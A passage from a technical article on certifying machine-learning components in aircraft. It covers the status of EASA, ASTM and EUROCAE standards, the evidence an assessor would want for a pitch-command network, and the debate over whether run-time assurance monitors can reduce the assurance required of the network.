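| EASA's proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None yet |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects |
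| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposal | None yet |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published | Voluntary |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | None yet |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published | Information only |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Voluntary |

EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. In August 2025, WG-114, the group writing the standard, was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. A study of how the standard might cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

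Publication won't make ED-324 binding, and regulators may not accept it as it stands. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA worried the standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking, and that the FAA, the US regulator, thought it focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished network.

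EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act, proposing general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but doesn't mention a second. EASA's programme for its own AI conference that month describes the rulemaking as ongoing.

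In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. The comment period ended on 12 August. In the meantime, EASA can approve individual systems by agreeing special conditions with the applicant, and the FAA has a similar procedure.

The FAA has used this procedure for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, so that a mistake would do little harm. Even so, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, being only one component of a larger system did not reduce the usual requirements for the network.

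### Evidence for a pitch-command network

For the cargo aircraft, an assessor would probably want at least the following evidence.

| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Source of each limit | The calculation or flight test behind the number, the weights and speeds it covers, and the allowance for delays |
| Independence | A list of everything the network, limiter and autopilot share, with the effect of each shared part failing |
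| Boundary tests | Results at, just inside and just outside every limit, and for NaN, on the final software |
| Fallback tests | Forced handovers in every phase of flight, including at the lowest permitted height and from the steepest permitted descent |
| Limiter activity | Interventions per flight hour, with their causes, compared with a target set in advance |
| The network itself | Accuracy of the raw output across the operating conditions, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input |
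| Loss of the network | How often it happens and how dangerous it is in each phase of flight |
| Changes | Which of these tests the developers will repeat after retraining |

The first row requires both the angle at which the aircraft becomes unsafe and an earlier angle at which the monitor acts. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard separates this threshold from the hard limit, which the aircraft must never exceed. Suppose the nose must never drop more than 15 degrees below the horizon, and a faulty command lowers it by 10 degrees per second. The sensors and monitor need 0.1 seconds, the autopilot takes another 0.1 seconds to respond, and the nose keeps dropping at the same rate for 0.3 seconds after that. The nose falls 5 degrees in this half-second, so the monitor must act by 10 degrees. A monitor set to act at 14 degrees would pass every boundary test at that angle and still allow the nose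 to reach 19 degrees.

How often a limiter may act depends on how reliable the fallback is. If the fallback is an autopilot that fails to recover the aircraft in 1 of every 1,000 handovers, and the engineers can accept one such failure in 10 million hours, the limiter may act at most once in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours of representative flying or simulation without an intervention. If the limiter instead acts once every 10 hours, the autopilot may fail in at most 1 of every million handovers. The safety case for the limiter therefore needs evidence about the network, because the network determines how often the fallback has to work.

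The 2017 edition also advises manufacturers to test the complex function even with the monitor in place, and to treat repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the function isn't working properly.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to measure in the finished network, including its expected error, the confidence in that estimate, its response to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside the intended conditions. A limiter can't supply any of these figures. Range verification can help with some of them, for example by proving how much the command can change when a sensor reading changes slightly.

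### The dispute over requiring less evidence

Supporters of run-time assurance argue that the usual evidence that software is safe is often impossible to produce for a network. Under ordinary software standards, developers must trace each line of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight this way. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the usual measure of how much code tests run is also of little use, because a single input can exercise the whole network. A small monitor doesn't have these problems. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a network may still contain surprises, but that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety.

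ASTM says its approach also lets developers improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Otherwise, they could have to produce much of the evidence again after each retraining, which might discourage them from correcting a known weakness.

According to slides from NASA, whose research led to the standard, the FAA supported the idea early on and called it "the golden ring for certifying autonomy".

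In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), who work for EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, argue against letting a limiter stand in for trust in the network. They criticise the 2017 edition of ASTM's standard, which EASA does not accept as a way to comply with its rules. They give an example where the approach can work. A network steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line, and a monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far. But even here stopping isn't always safe, because a stationary aircraft on a runway may be in the path of another.

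They argue that finding a safe recovery in flight may be the hardest part of the design. The monitor may be just as hard to build. It can detect that the network has missed another aircraft only by finding that aircraft itself, which may take a system as complex as the network. In that case, they suggest, developers would do better to put the extra effort into the network. They also warn that switching between controllers can produce unexpected behaviour.

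Finally, even a perfect monitor can only detect the network's failures, not prevent them. Suppose the cargo aircraft's network uses a camera to guide landings in fog, and the conventional autopilot can't take over that task. If the limiter rejects the network's commands once every 1,000 flight hours, and the aircraft spends 1% of its flight time in this phase, the aircraft loses its guidance while landing in fog about once every 100,000 hours. That rate is 100 times the guide figure for a hazardous failure. If every rejection is correct, a better limiter can't reduce it. The engineers need a more reliable network, a second means of landing, or a rule against landing in fog.

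The two sides partly agree. ASTM doesn't recommend its approach for every system, and its coverage rule excludes the foggy landing because no recovery function works there. Cima and colleagues accept the approach where a simple monitor and a safe recovery exist. They and ASTM disagree about how often those conditions hold and whether meeting them should lower the network's assurance level. Cima and colleagues would keep that level high, though they leave open whether future work could justify some credit for a monitor. The case for requiring less evidence is good for errors that the limiter can catch and the fallback can handle, but poor for in-range errors and for loss of the function.

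Cima and colleagues recommend giving the network a narrower task instead. For the cargo aircraft, the network would only estimate the runway's position from each camera image. Conventional software would combine these estimates over time, compare them with other sensors and calculate the pitch command. Engineers could then measure the network's error in metres against the runway's known position, which is easier than judging whether a pitch command was right.

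Engineers can check a network more completely when they already know every right answer. ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid collisions, uses precalculated tables that are difficult to fit on certified aircraft computers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that networks can compress the tables but introduce errors. It describes a hybrid design, Safety Net, that combines networks with other components to save memory while keeping the data correct. Developers can compare its output with the original tables to find wrong values that a range check would accept. A network that lands an aircraft by camera has no such table, because nobody can list every image it might receive.
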